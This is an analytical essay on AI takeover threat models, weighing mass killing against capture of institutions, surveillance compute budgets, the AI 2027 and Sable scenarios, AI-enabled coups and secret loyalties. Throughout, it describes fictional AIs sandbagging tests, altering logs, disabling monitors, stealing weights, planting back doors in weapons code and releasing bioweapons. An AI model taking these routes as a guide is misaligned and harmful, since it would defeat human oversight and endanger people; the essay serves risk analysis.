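One reader of the post thought that killing nearly everyone to make a takeover easier was by far the most plausible route to extinction. The reader argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would still face threats from missiles, sabotage and a competing AI, and that an engineered virus would remove all of these at once. But the reader expected the AI to wait until it or humanity had built enough robots, because before then the virus would also kill the people the AI needed for repairs.

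Greenblatt doubts that early mass killing would help an AI much. It would make events harder to predict and provoke a stronger response, when the AI could instead keep quietly building up power. He also asks about the "marginal returns to death", meaning whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. Killing fewer people might even help the AI keep human allies during a transitional period. He notes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy.

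Other readers answered that coup leaders spare people because they want someone to rule over, and that an AI would not want this. That is a good answer if the AI is self-sufficient. But an AI that still needs tens of millions of workers has much the same reason to keep people alive as a coup leader does, or as the taxing AI in Thompson's model.

Which of these pressures is stronger probably depends on whether people know what is happening. An AI that has no robots but can secretly bribe, persuade and hack has time to gather allies and little to gain from a massacre. If governments discover the takeover halfway through and prepare to shut the AI down, it no longer has time or allies, and it may prefer a desperate attack to certain defeat. A half-finished capture could therefore be more dangerous to the public than a completed one, at least in the short run.

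### How many deaths an AI could afford

Partial killing, in which an AI kills many people but not enough to ruin the economy it needs, best suits an AI that both fears and needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about such an AI. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable worries that people will build a competitor, but still depends on their technological infrastructure. It decides it needs a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The virus causes a mild illness and then, about a month later, up to 12 types of cancer. A smaller AI related to Sable, already in use around the world, can design a personal cure after studying a patient's genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU on Earth to running it.

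In the story, 10% of humanity is dead six months after the outbreak. AI researchers have died at a higher rate than other people because many of them attended a conference in San Francisco while the virus was first spreading. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories later begin making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Killing some people is thus a way of capturing institutions. Hospitals, governments and chip owners hand control to the AI because their survival now depends on it, and few of them would think of this as surrender. The details are meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

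Killing only part of the population would be harder if Sable couldn't choose who survives. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI relies on 1,000 specialised skills and that only ten people in the world have each one. A skill survives if at least one of those ten people does. If people die at random, the chance of losing a given skill is the share of people who die, raised to the tenth power.

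| Share of people who die | Skills lost, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 30% | Almost certainly none |
| 50% | About 1 |
| 70% | About 28 |
| 90% | About 350 |

Losses are negligible up to a certain death toll and then rise very quickly. In practice, that point would come sooner than the table suggests, because one surviving expert cannot run a chip factory while training a new workforce, and a power station needs its crew every day. Still, an AI that needs skilled labour might kill a third of humanity if it expected to benefit from their deaths. It would have a much stronger reason not to kill nine people in ten, unless it could pick out the workers it needs and keep alive everyone who feeds, treats and supplies them.

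An AI might also be unable to stop the deaths at the number it wanted. John-Clark Levin argued against Greenblatt's middling figure in 2026, calling halfway extermination "a narrow target" in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts. Hospitals, power grids and supply chains hold deaths down during a disaster until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths can jump more than tenfold. Levin also expects people to resist desperately once they see what is happening, and either defeat the AI early or be exterminated because they threaten it. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though the fatal ones often kill everyone on board.

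Levin's argument implies that a dependent AI has an extra reason to avoid mass killing, because it could not be sure that a planned toll of 20% would stay at 20%. Yet he estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure comes from a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 89% follows if the 63% contains no takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases, since (29 + 4)/37 is 0.89. On that reading, Levin assumes that no takeover will kill fewer than 1% of people, so his figure leaves out a quiet capture of institutions and is not evidence against one.

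Nuclear war would be a particularly poor tool for an AI that needs an electricity grid. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking communications, then rebuild with just enough working robots and factories. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill under 25% of humanity, but the damage to cities, power lines and trade would matter more to a dependent AI than the number of deaths.

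### Watching people instead of killing them

An AI that needs people alive might watch them so that it could stop anyone who tried to shut it down or build a rival. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people sounds much easier than building a surveillance system that catches every such attempt while people do their best to evade it. The AI would also need to be very confident in its surveillance, because if it gave human welfare only a thousandth of the weight it gave its other aims, even a small chance of a successful revolt could outweigh any wish to leave people alone.

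A participant in an online discussion of this problem worked out how closely a fairly weak AI could watch everyone. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The calculation supposes that training the AI used the equivalent of 2 × 10^15 tokens over six months, and that running a model is five times as efficient as training it. The same computers could then process 10^16 tokens in the next six months. Six months contain about 259,000 minutes, so for 8 billion people the budget is

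10^16 / (8 × 10^9 × 259,000) ≈ 5 tokens per person per minute.

That is about four words a minute, or 7,000 tokens a day, which has to cover a person's speech, messages, web searches and anything they write on paper. It would also leave no computing power for the AI's other work. The participant concluded that a weak AI might struggle to watch everyone, and wondered whether watching the top 10% would be enough.

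Narrowing the group changes the answer a great deal. A person talking without a pause produces very roughly 200 tokens a minute.

| People watched | Tokens per person per minute |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone) | 5 |
| 800 million (a tenth) | 48 |
| 50 million | 770 |
| 1 million | 39,000 |

An AI watching 50 million people could read everything they said and wrote and still have spare capacity. Cotra and Lee think today's AIs need about that many workers. The two groups would overlap, since the people who run power stations, data centres and chip factories are among those best placed to sabotage them. The AI could neither kill these workers nor ignore them, but it would have enough capacity to watch them closely.

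The budget for watching everyone now looks too small as well. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, or nearly 2 × 10^16 in six months. That is almost twice the budget in the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have written 0.5 billion to 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, or 4 to 150 tokens per person per minute. But surveillance is mostly reading, which takes much less computing per token than writing. In Epoch AI's examples, the model reads 8 to 128 tokens for each one it writes, so the same chips could read roughly 500 to 1,200 tokens per person per minute. This is more than anyone can say in a minute, and Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year.

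Video takes far more computation. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated that processing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million American security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming 1,000 tokens a frame, or 6,000 tokens a minute for each camera. On the original budget, an AI watching a million people could process video from several cameras per person, but one watching all of humanity would have to rely mostly on text and sound.

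Access is therefore becoming a bigger obstacle to mass surveillance than computing power. An AI hiding on a few thousand stolen chips could not do any of this. It would need to control large data centres, as well as the phone networks, email providers and camera systems that collect the data. It could get both by capturing the companies that own them, but those companies would have to stay in business for the data to keep coming. Engineers at a cloud company might notice that a large share of its chips was doing work no customer had paid for, unless the AI also controlled the accounts or a government had ordered the surveillance for its own reasons.

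Watching only key people would also leave gaps. The AI would have to know in advance who mattered, and it might miss a retired engineer or a talented student. People who suspected it was listening could meet without their phones. And if the AI did detect a plot, it would need people to arrest the plotters unless it had robots.

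## Two scenarios in which control of institutions comes before mass killing

Two well-known stories about AI takeover describe an AI that works first through people and only later through robots. One is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its "race" ending, an AI wins the trust of the US government, has people build it a robot economy, and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the other, from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable kills part of humanity early on, and the survivors come to rely on it more.

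Stories like these can show that a sequence of events is consistent, but not that it is likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, said on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, that the team tried to choose the most likely course for large matters such as misalignment and government involvement, then filled in many details it considered unlikely. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The outcome could still be more likely than the story, because other events might lead to it.

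### The race ending of AI 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over most of its research during 2027. By September its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned and secretly plans to make its successor serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it seems well behaved. It still needs people for everything, including chips, electricity and permission to work.

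OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests they had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is circumstantial and China's leading AI company is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. This is the best chance to stop it, since OpenBrain could have gone back to an older model and lost little except its lead.

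In November Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 learns from the company's emails and messages what kind of evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure none appears. China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, but the US president turns them down. By December Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, most of whom talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice and brokers favours between politicians. The AI Futures Project deliberately gave Agent-5 no superhuman power to control minds, and thinks the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

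Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup that month, but it keeps working within the political system because people could probably still "pull the plug". In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. People still run the power stations, and in August officials had agreed to set up an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything suspicious happened. People lose control because nobody sees a reason to order a shutdown. Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it, and the officials who would give the order now rely on its advice.

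In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The economy booms, the government looks after people who lose their jobs, and people mock the critics who predicted disaster. The AI Futures Project's summary describes the government as "sufficiently captured" that it is very unlikely to shut the AI down. Agent-5 also convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument to the Chinese government about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones with few regulations, where AI plans the factories.

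The AI needs many people at this stage. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs the workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. They agree to this because of the pay and because they don't know what the factories are for, though Lee doubted that people would agree to work this way. A mass strike or a government order closing the zones might still set the AI back by years, but nobody who could organise either wants to.

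By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In the scenario, the zones would double in about a year on their own, and they double faster because they can trade with the rest of the economy. The table gives a rough count of the robots they would build between the start of 2029 and mid-2030 if output grew smoothly from a million a month.

| Time for robot output to double | Robots built by mid-2030 |
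|---|---|
| 12 months | About 32 million |
| 6 months | About 61 million |
| 3 months | About 270 million |

Cotra and Lee guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of human workers, and the AI economy of 2030 would be far larger. Robots can work day and night, but 32 million would still leave little margin for an AI that wanted to be certain of surviving. The killing could therefore come as early as mid-2030 only if robot production grew very fast. If Lee is right that going from a good prototype to 100 million affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years, the captured society of 2028 would last much longer than it does in the story.

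In 2029 the United States and China agree to end their arms race and replace both of their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs proposed the deal and designed the successor themselves. It serves a compromise between their own aims, though it is supposed to help both countries flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace their chips, but they can only confirm which chips are running, not what goals the AI running on them has. The deal also removes the last rival that could have exposed or fought Agent-5, the American AI. Until then, China's AI had been the only party that really understood what Agent-5 was doing.

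By late 2029 the robot economy needs very little from people. A few industries still sell to it, managers and political leaders do their jobs only as a formality, and most other people live on a generous public income. Consensus-1 keeps waiting, because more time improves its odds and people trust it more with each quiet week. In early 2030 it still asks permission before building on land that people use. About three months later it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

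The AIs therefore capture institutions as a step towards destroying humanity. Lifland told AXRP that the AIs in the story are "not in a rush" and wait until they are almost certain they can survive on their own. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, also expected no attack until AI had automated enough of the economy "to survive without us". Both accept AI Impacts' point that killing people too early would be suicide for the AI. In the story, though, people lose control about two years before the AI stops needing them. During those years, people could use their labour as leverage, but only if they knew they were in a conflict.

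The AI already has all the power it needs by 2029, so the killing adds nothing to the takeover. Lifland regards human deaths as "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, and the bioweapon as one way they might happen. But whether people die depends on the AI's goals. Agent-4's drives include almost no concern for human preferences, whereas Greenblatt thinks many AIs would care at least slightly and that sparing people would require very little of them. With such an AI, the scenario could end in 2029 with the institutions captured and the people alive.

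### Whether people would have defences too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but objected to its ending. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that it gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He thought that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and virus sensors.

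Buterin guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that detected unfamiliar genetic sequences would also make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed. He expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To protect people against manipulation, he wants them, starting with politicians and officials, to have AIs on their own devices that check what other AIs tell them.

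He claims that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a strong position to protect, though he doesn't think these measures would guarantee that people won. It would deter a dependent AI most, because a botched attack could wreck the economy that keeps it running. By mid-2030, however, Consensus-1 has its robots and no longer needs people, so a partial failure would seriously harm it only if the survivors could fight back.

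Buterin's defences depend on three conditions. Some local authorities, human or AI, must run their own physical security without being controlled by Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. All three conditions are limits on institutional capture, and in the race ending the AI has already overcome the political ones before it attacks. His argument is therefore a stronger case for preventing capture than for expecting people to survive after it.

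Kokotajlo answered in a forum discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A small company might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain or its AI could use regulation to hold the company back. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that AIs in the hostile coalition would develop the defensive technology, and they could build it badly or not at all. He thought even hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that defences would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI.

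The researcher Tom Davidson thought this kind of sabotage might expose the AI. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list separately. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo replied that people would argue endlessly about such evidence. He said outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do to avoid concentrating power, find that it was doing none of them, and still fail to convince others that this was sinister.

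Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought OpenAI would respond to pressure from the US government and most of civil society, and that a company's whole staff had similar power over its AIs. Kokotajlo granted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI. He had been imagining a few worried junior employees whose leaders trusted it. Davidson's test could therefore expose an AI early on, but would do little once the AI had won over the people who decide how to respond to the result.

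They also disagreed about whether rival AIs would protect people. Kokotajlo feared that a well-aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose, while Davidson thought six months mattered little when factories and other infrastructure take years to build. Finnveden expected several misaligned AIs to join forces against people and divide the gains, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the scenario. Another participant suggested that one of these AIs might do better by siding with people in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Someone else replied that people could never enforce such a deal against a superintelligence.

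Kokotajlo conceded that the real events would probably be messier and could look more like a war than a single strike. An AI that still depended on the power grid would have good reason to avoid such a war.

### How Sable makes people depend on it

Sable starts with much less than Agent-5. According to SuperSummary, its fictional developer, Galvanic, tests it overnight on mathematics problems, using 200,000 GPUs. Sable knows that the engineers will later train it to think more in whatever way produced its answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems to fix them in all its future copies. It also leaves the most famous problem unsolved. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a passage in which solving that problem would bring Sable "more attention than it wants". Galvanic is pleased with the results and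 releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later. At first, Sable needs people only to train and distribute it, which they already planned to do.

Once the copies are running on customers' networks, they begin to coordinate. They steal the eight-terabyte file that contains the model. They also use some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted company computing to get 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of what Sable had on its first night. Sable still can't safely make itself smarter, because training might change its aims. Agent-4 solves the same problem within weeks, and this difference is an important reason why Sable needs the human economy for so much longer relative to its ambitions.

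Sable breaks into Galvanic, replaces a forthcoming product called Sable-mini with a version of its own design, and alters the logs to hide the change. Once Galvanic releases Sable-mini, Sable can study people all over the world and decide how to influence them. It has captured a product that hospitals and governments will later be unable to do without, though its cults and its laboratory in a barn make it look marginal. Unlike Agent-5, Sable doesn't need any official to trust it, or even to know what it is doing.

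Sable gets physical work done by befriending, paying or deceiving people. Its copies earn money as remote freelancers and use AI-generated video to get through job interviews. They influence lobbyists, bribe biologists, fund questionable foreign laboratories and promote laboratory equipment that an AI can operate. Sable then sabotages its competitors by corrupting their training runs, creating scandals and introducing subtle flaws into chips. But it can't reach some military laboratories because they have no connection to outside networks. Sable turns to the virus, which kills only some people, partly because it can't capture everyone who might build a rival.

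A researcher at a virology institute in San Francisco is blamed for the outbreak. He says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested, but in the logs, the AI repeatedly warns him against it. The authorities therefore have someone to arrest and little reason to look further.

Before the outbreak, Sable needs people, but they could manage without it. Afterwards, they need Sable-mini to design their cancer treatments, so even an official who suspected the AI would hesitate to switch it off, because patients would die. The cancers come back a year later, so patients keep needing new treatments. Meanwhile, new robots replace workers as they die, which reduces the number of people Sable has to keep alive. Agent-5 creates a similar dependence through high wages and good advice, and doesn't need to kill anyone until the end.

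For a while, a shrinking human population runs the world's infrastructure alongside the robots. About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its aims. It becomes superintelligent and develops molecular factories in about a week. It then no longer needs people or the robots they built. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, though the heat from its reactors could kill them anyway.

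*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes the story as an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that an AI would need this middle period. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and that it would have become superintelligent straight away. Sable would then have captured almost no institutions and depended very little on people. The story illustrates what a fairly weak AI might do, but it is poor evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to work through human institutions for years.

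Some reviewers found the book unconvincing. In her *Asterisk* review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that many of the book's examples don't quite make sense and that it leaves premises unexplained. *The Spectator* called its argument urgent but "not well developed".

Sable also has abilities that current AIs lack. It has a humanlike long-term memory, works as a single mind across many thousands of chips, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context removed these abilities when it retold the story in a 40-minute video. Its version of Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in words, and it argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. But an AI that reasons in words is easier to catch. The AI Futures Project wrote of its own scenario that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly honestly in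 English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

Buterin's objection also applies to Sable. If hospitals could use several independent AIs to design cancer treatments, they would not have to rely on Sable-mini. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story has only one AI as smart as Sable partly for realism.

### What the forecasters have changed

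MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Real events would include strange turns, which can delay AI progress more than they can speed it up. The most likely single story might therefore have people losing control at the end of 2027, even if the median date was around 2030 or 2031. Lifland partly agreed on AXRP, saying the team should perhaps have included more wild events, though critics would then have seized on them. *Thoughts on AI 2027* also said the scenario gave humanoid robots too large a role, since there are already billions of people who can follow instructions. If that is right, a captured society could work for the AI for longer, because replacing people would be less urgent.

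The dates have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for rapid AI self-improvement had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, and that other members of the team expected it later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In July 2025, the team pushed back its median forecast for fully automated coding by a year and a half. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

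Alexander has since credited the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That prediction was a success, but it covers the years before the AI captures any institutions, so it is little evidence of whether governments would come to trust an AI as they do in the story. One participant in the forum discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, who helps run war games on the subject, now thinks the race between companies is closer than in the scenario. A closer race could give people the competing AIs that Buterin hopes for, or it could produce more misaligned AIs with reason to make a deal.

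The project's next scenario, which Alexander described in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast. It starts from similar conditions, but the United States and China make a deal while people can still check its terms. They find about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They then hold AI at about the level of the best human minds for roughly ten years while they work on alignment. This scenario also has special economic zones, but all the parties monitor them closely, so it would be much harder for an AI to build a robot economy there for its own purposes.

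Around 2040, once governments are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power by force. Human leaders in both countries still make everyday policy. To an ordinary citizen, this might look a lot like 2029 in the race ending, when presidents and managers also kept their jobs while AI controlled the weapons. But the AIs' aims are different, and people would have to determine what those aims are before the handover, because afterwards they could no longer take the weapons back by force.

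## Taking a state from within, and the problem of the armed forces

In *AI 2027*, an AI gains control of a government mainly by advising it. Most of the detailed writing on using AI to take over a modern state is instead about a human plotter, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. The paper assumes AI systems that beat the top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and works out what one person could do with them. A misaligned AI that still needed people would, much like a coup leader, want a working state that follows its orders.

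### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers must turn up and civil servants must carry out decisions, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The first danger Forethought describes is that a leader could replace these people with AIs openly loyal to that leader alone. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one illustration, a government facing a hostile rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so having the robots follow his orders seems natural. The developers train them to obey both him and the law but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. A clearer rule would be hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal.

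The second danger is secret loyalty, an AI's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. In April 2025, when the paper came out, anyone attempting this would have needed a lot of technical help, and the deceptive AIs that researchers had built were easy to catch. But once AIs do AI research, an executive could have them insert the loyalty without any other human knowing, and each generation of AI could pass it on to the next. An army might test its software carefully before buying it and still miss the loyalty, because the tampering happened several generations earlier and the AI had worked hard to pass the tests.

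The third danger is that a few people have the strongest systems to themselves. Many employees of AI companies can now use the newest models, and the public gets them some months later. Forethought expects access to narrow as development becomes more expensive, companies hold back dangerous abilities, and the researchers who needed access lose their jobs to AI. The few people who still have access could also hide how capable their systems are by telling them to do badly on tests. Unlike the other two dangers, this one could arise even if no army or ministry used AI.

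Forethought describes four ways to turn these advantages into military force. A leader could give orders to robots built to obey him, or a developer could command robots that were secretly loyal to it. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over autonomous weapons, disabling some and using the rest. That is more plausible if one company's AIs designed most of the weapons, since the weapons might all have the same flaws. Finally, someone could design and build a new arsenal in secret, using robots so that no worker could report it. Only this last method would work against an army still made up of humans.

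A coup could also use ordinary soldiers. In another of Forethought's illustrations, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few conspirators hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer gives up because the others seem to have done so. Plotters have often seized radio stations to create this impression, but a trusted adviser could speak to every officer separately.

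### The company chief who never needs a coup

The AI Futures Project illustrates the second danger with a story about OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*. The story assumes that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. The project admits that these assumptions are in tension. In the story, OpenBrain has a clear lead over its rivals, and its chief executive wants power and takes it when he sees the chance.

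In mid-2027 the chief expects the government to take control of AI soon. He wants the company's AIs to be secretly loyal to him, but he lacks the technical skill and doesn't dare ask an engineer, so he asks a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. It says it needs some monitors switched off, some logs altered, and access to certain databases and computers. He already has many of the permissions, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by telling them he is investigating spies. A team of Agent-3 copies then retrains the company's AIs on doctored data. The next model, Agent-4, seems to follow the company's rules but really works for him.

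Soon afterwards the president puts a committee in charge of OpenBrain, and the chief loses his special access. This comes too late, because the AI that the committee supervises is already loyal to him. When other members consider grabbing power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The government then hands the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' suspicious chiefs insist on examining Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, with their own AIs, but they find nothing, and officials attribute their doubts to envy. The armed forces are wary of building Agent-5 into weapons, so they ask it to write simpler AIs for autonomous weapons, and it hides back doors in the code.

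The chief never uses the back doors. Agent-5 writes his speeches, adjusts social media in his favour and quietly sabotages his opponents. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, and eventually Chinese diplomats settle everything with him before they meet the president. He has captured the process by which the government makes decisions, but Congress and the presidency remain intact, and most people live in peace and growing comfort.

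Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself doesn't take over. They think the chance is higher if small groups are included. If the chance of an AI takeover is 40%, the overall chance of a lone chief executive becoming dictator this way is about 1% to 12%.

One reader of the story doubted that such subtle manipulation could achieve so much, guessing that it might multiply someone's odds of gaining power by ten at most, which would raise a 1% chance to about 9%. The reader thought that TikTok could probably never have put a strongly pro-Chinese candidate into office, and that people who lose power tend to notice when something underhanded has happened. The reader partly conceded after learning that Agent-5 is supposed to be far better at politics than any human. The story's author thought that top human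 ability might be enough for an AI that knew what every politician wanted and could influence all of them at once, but also stressed that the chief starts out with power and prestige.

### The same plan without the human

A misaligned AI attempting the same plan could do some of it more easily than the chief and some of it not at all.

| What the plan requires | Could a misaligned AI do it alone? |
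|---|---|
| Switching off monitors and changing logs | Only by hacking or deceiving people, since it has no authority over staff |
| Passing a hidden aim to later AIs | Yes, and the aim would be its own |
| Hiding back doors in weapons code | Yes, if the armed forces asked it to write the code |
| Giving officials biased advice | Yes |
| Holding public office | No |
| Winning public loyalty | Probably only on behalf of a human |
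| Keeping trusted allies | Only while they were well paid or didn't know whom they served |

The AI's lack of public office matters most. The AI Futures Project suggests that the chief could become president in the middle of a term, much as Gerald Ford did in 1974. The vice president would resign over a scandal that Agent-5 had found or invented, the president would nominate the chief as a replacement, and then the president would leave office too. Nobody could nominate Agent-5 itself, and generals follow a president's orders because of the office, so even an AI with better judgment than any president would need someone in that office to sign the orders.

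The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concludes that an AI would have to keep its rule secret, because nobody would be happy to be ruled by it. It might secretly advise the leadership of a country like North Korea and stand behind an elected politician in the United States. Doing both at once would be difficult, and while it was busy with one country, other AIs could take over others. The human front would also be a weak point, because politicians lose elections and one who discovered the truth could order a shutdown, so the AI would be safer with someone who believed he was in charge.

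The chief in the story is such a person. The AI Futures Project points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether his AI was serving him or exploiting him. He couldn't tell either, since he can't inspect its goals. Forethought thinks a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A commenter on the story added that an AI trained to hide one loyalty from its monitors would have learned to hide any aim from them.

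A human conspirator could therefore supply the permissions, official positions and allies that a misaligned AI lacks, so precautions against ambitious executives also help against misaligned AI. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to training data and the inner workings of models, and designing security that even senior executives can't get around. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop a company's chief from corrupting its AIs, and that this would be much easier than preventing misalignment. Someone who gives an AI a secret loyalty changes logs and asks for unusual access, while misalignment can arise in training without anyone doing anything suspicious.

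### Stalin as a precedent

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that an AI would not need superhuman abilities to capture a state. In an online discussion, he pointed out that Joseph Stalin became dictator of Russia with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. People often reply that they would shut an AI down if they caught it seeking power by foul means. Byrnes noted that Stalin's colleagues could have said they would jail him for the same thing, but they did not jail him.

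The other participant answered that Stalin was patient and already had considerable power as General Secretary of the Communist Party. He built up a group of loyalists, made and broke alliances as it suited him, and later used violence to show that nobody was safe. He also didn't have to create a civilisation from nothing. Others, such as Trotsky, had handled the logistics of the civil war, and the party had popular support and an industrial base. The participant thought most successful coups worked similarly, with one group persuading everyone else to treat it as the new centre of power rather than defeating its rivals in battle. The participant added that an AI takeover, if one ever happened, would probably happen the same way.

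This reply supports the case for institutional capture more than it refutes Byrnes. But it also suggests that Stalin's position mattered at least as much as his intelligence. His rivals were clever too, and most of them lost, so we can infer little from his success about how often clever schemers win. As general secretary, he could promote people who then owed him their careers. An AI that drew up shortlists for promotion might have some of the same influence, though the people it chose would not know they owed it their promotions. Stalin also didn't have to defeat an army, because the party he rose within already commanded one.

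Byrnes was more doubtful that an AI would need a state at all. He imagined that everyone on Earth had died, leaving an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could search houses and data centres for more chips and panels, make a new copy of itself for each set, and build more robots from scrap. Eventually it could make its own chips with electron beams, which is slow but much simpler than the industry's method. His opponent had predicted that the power grid would fail within days, but agreed that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly". He still expected the first AI with such abilities to need far more computing power than Byrnes assumed. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, an AI might have much less reason to keep a government running than if it needed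 Cotra and Lee's tens of millions of workers.

### Three routes to hard power

Stalin's example doesn't settle what would happen if an AI faced an army that opposed it. Jake Steckler, a research scholar at GovAI who once commanded a US Army company with attack helicopters, thinks many AI safety researchers underestimate this problem. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he says an AI could get hard power, the ability to compel people by force, in three ways. It could seize the weapons that armies already have, build its own, or convince armies not to fight.

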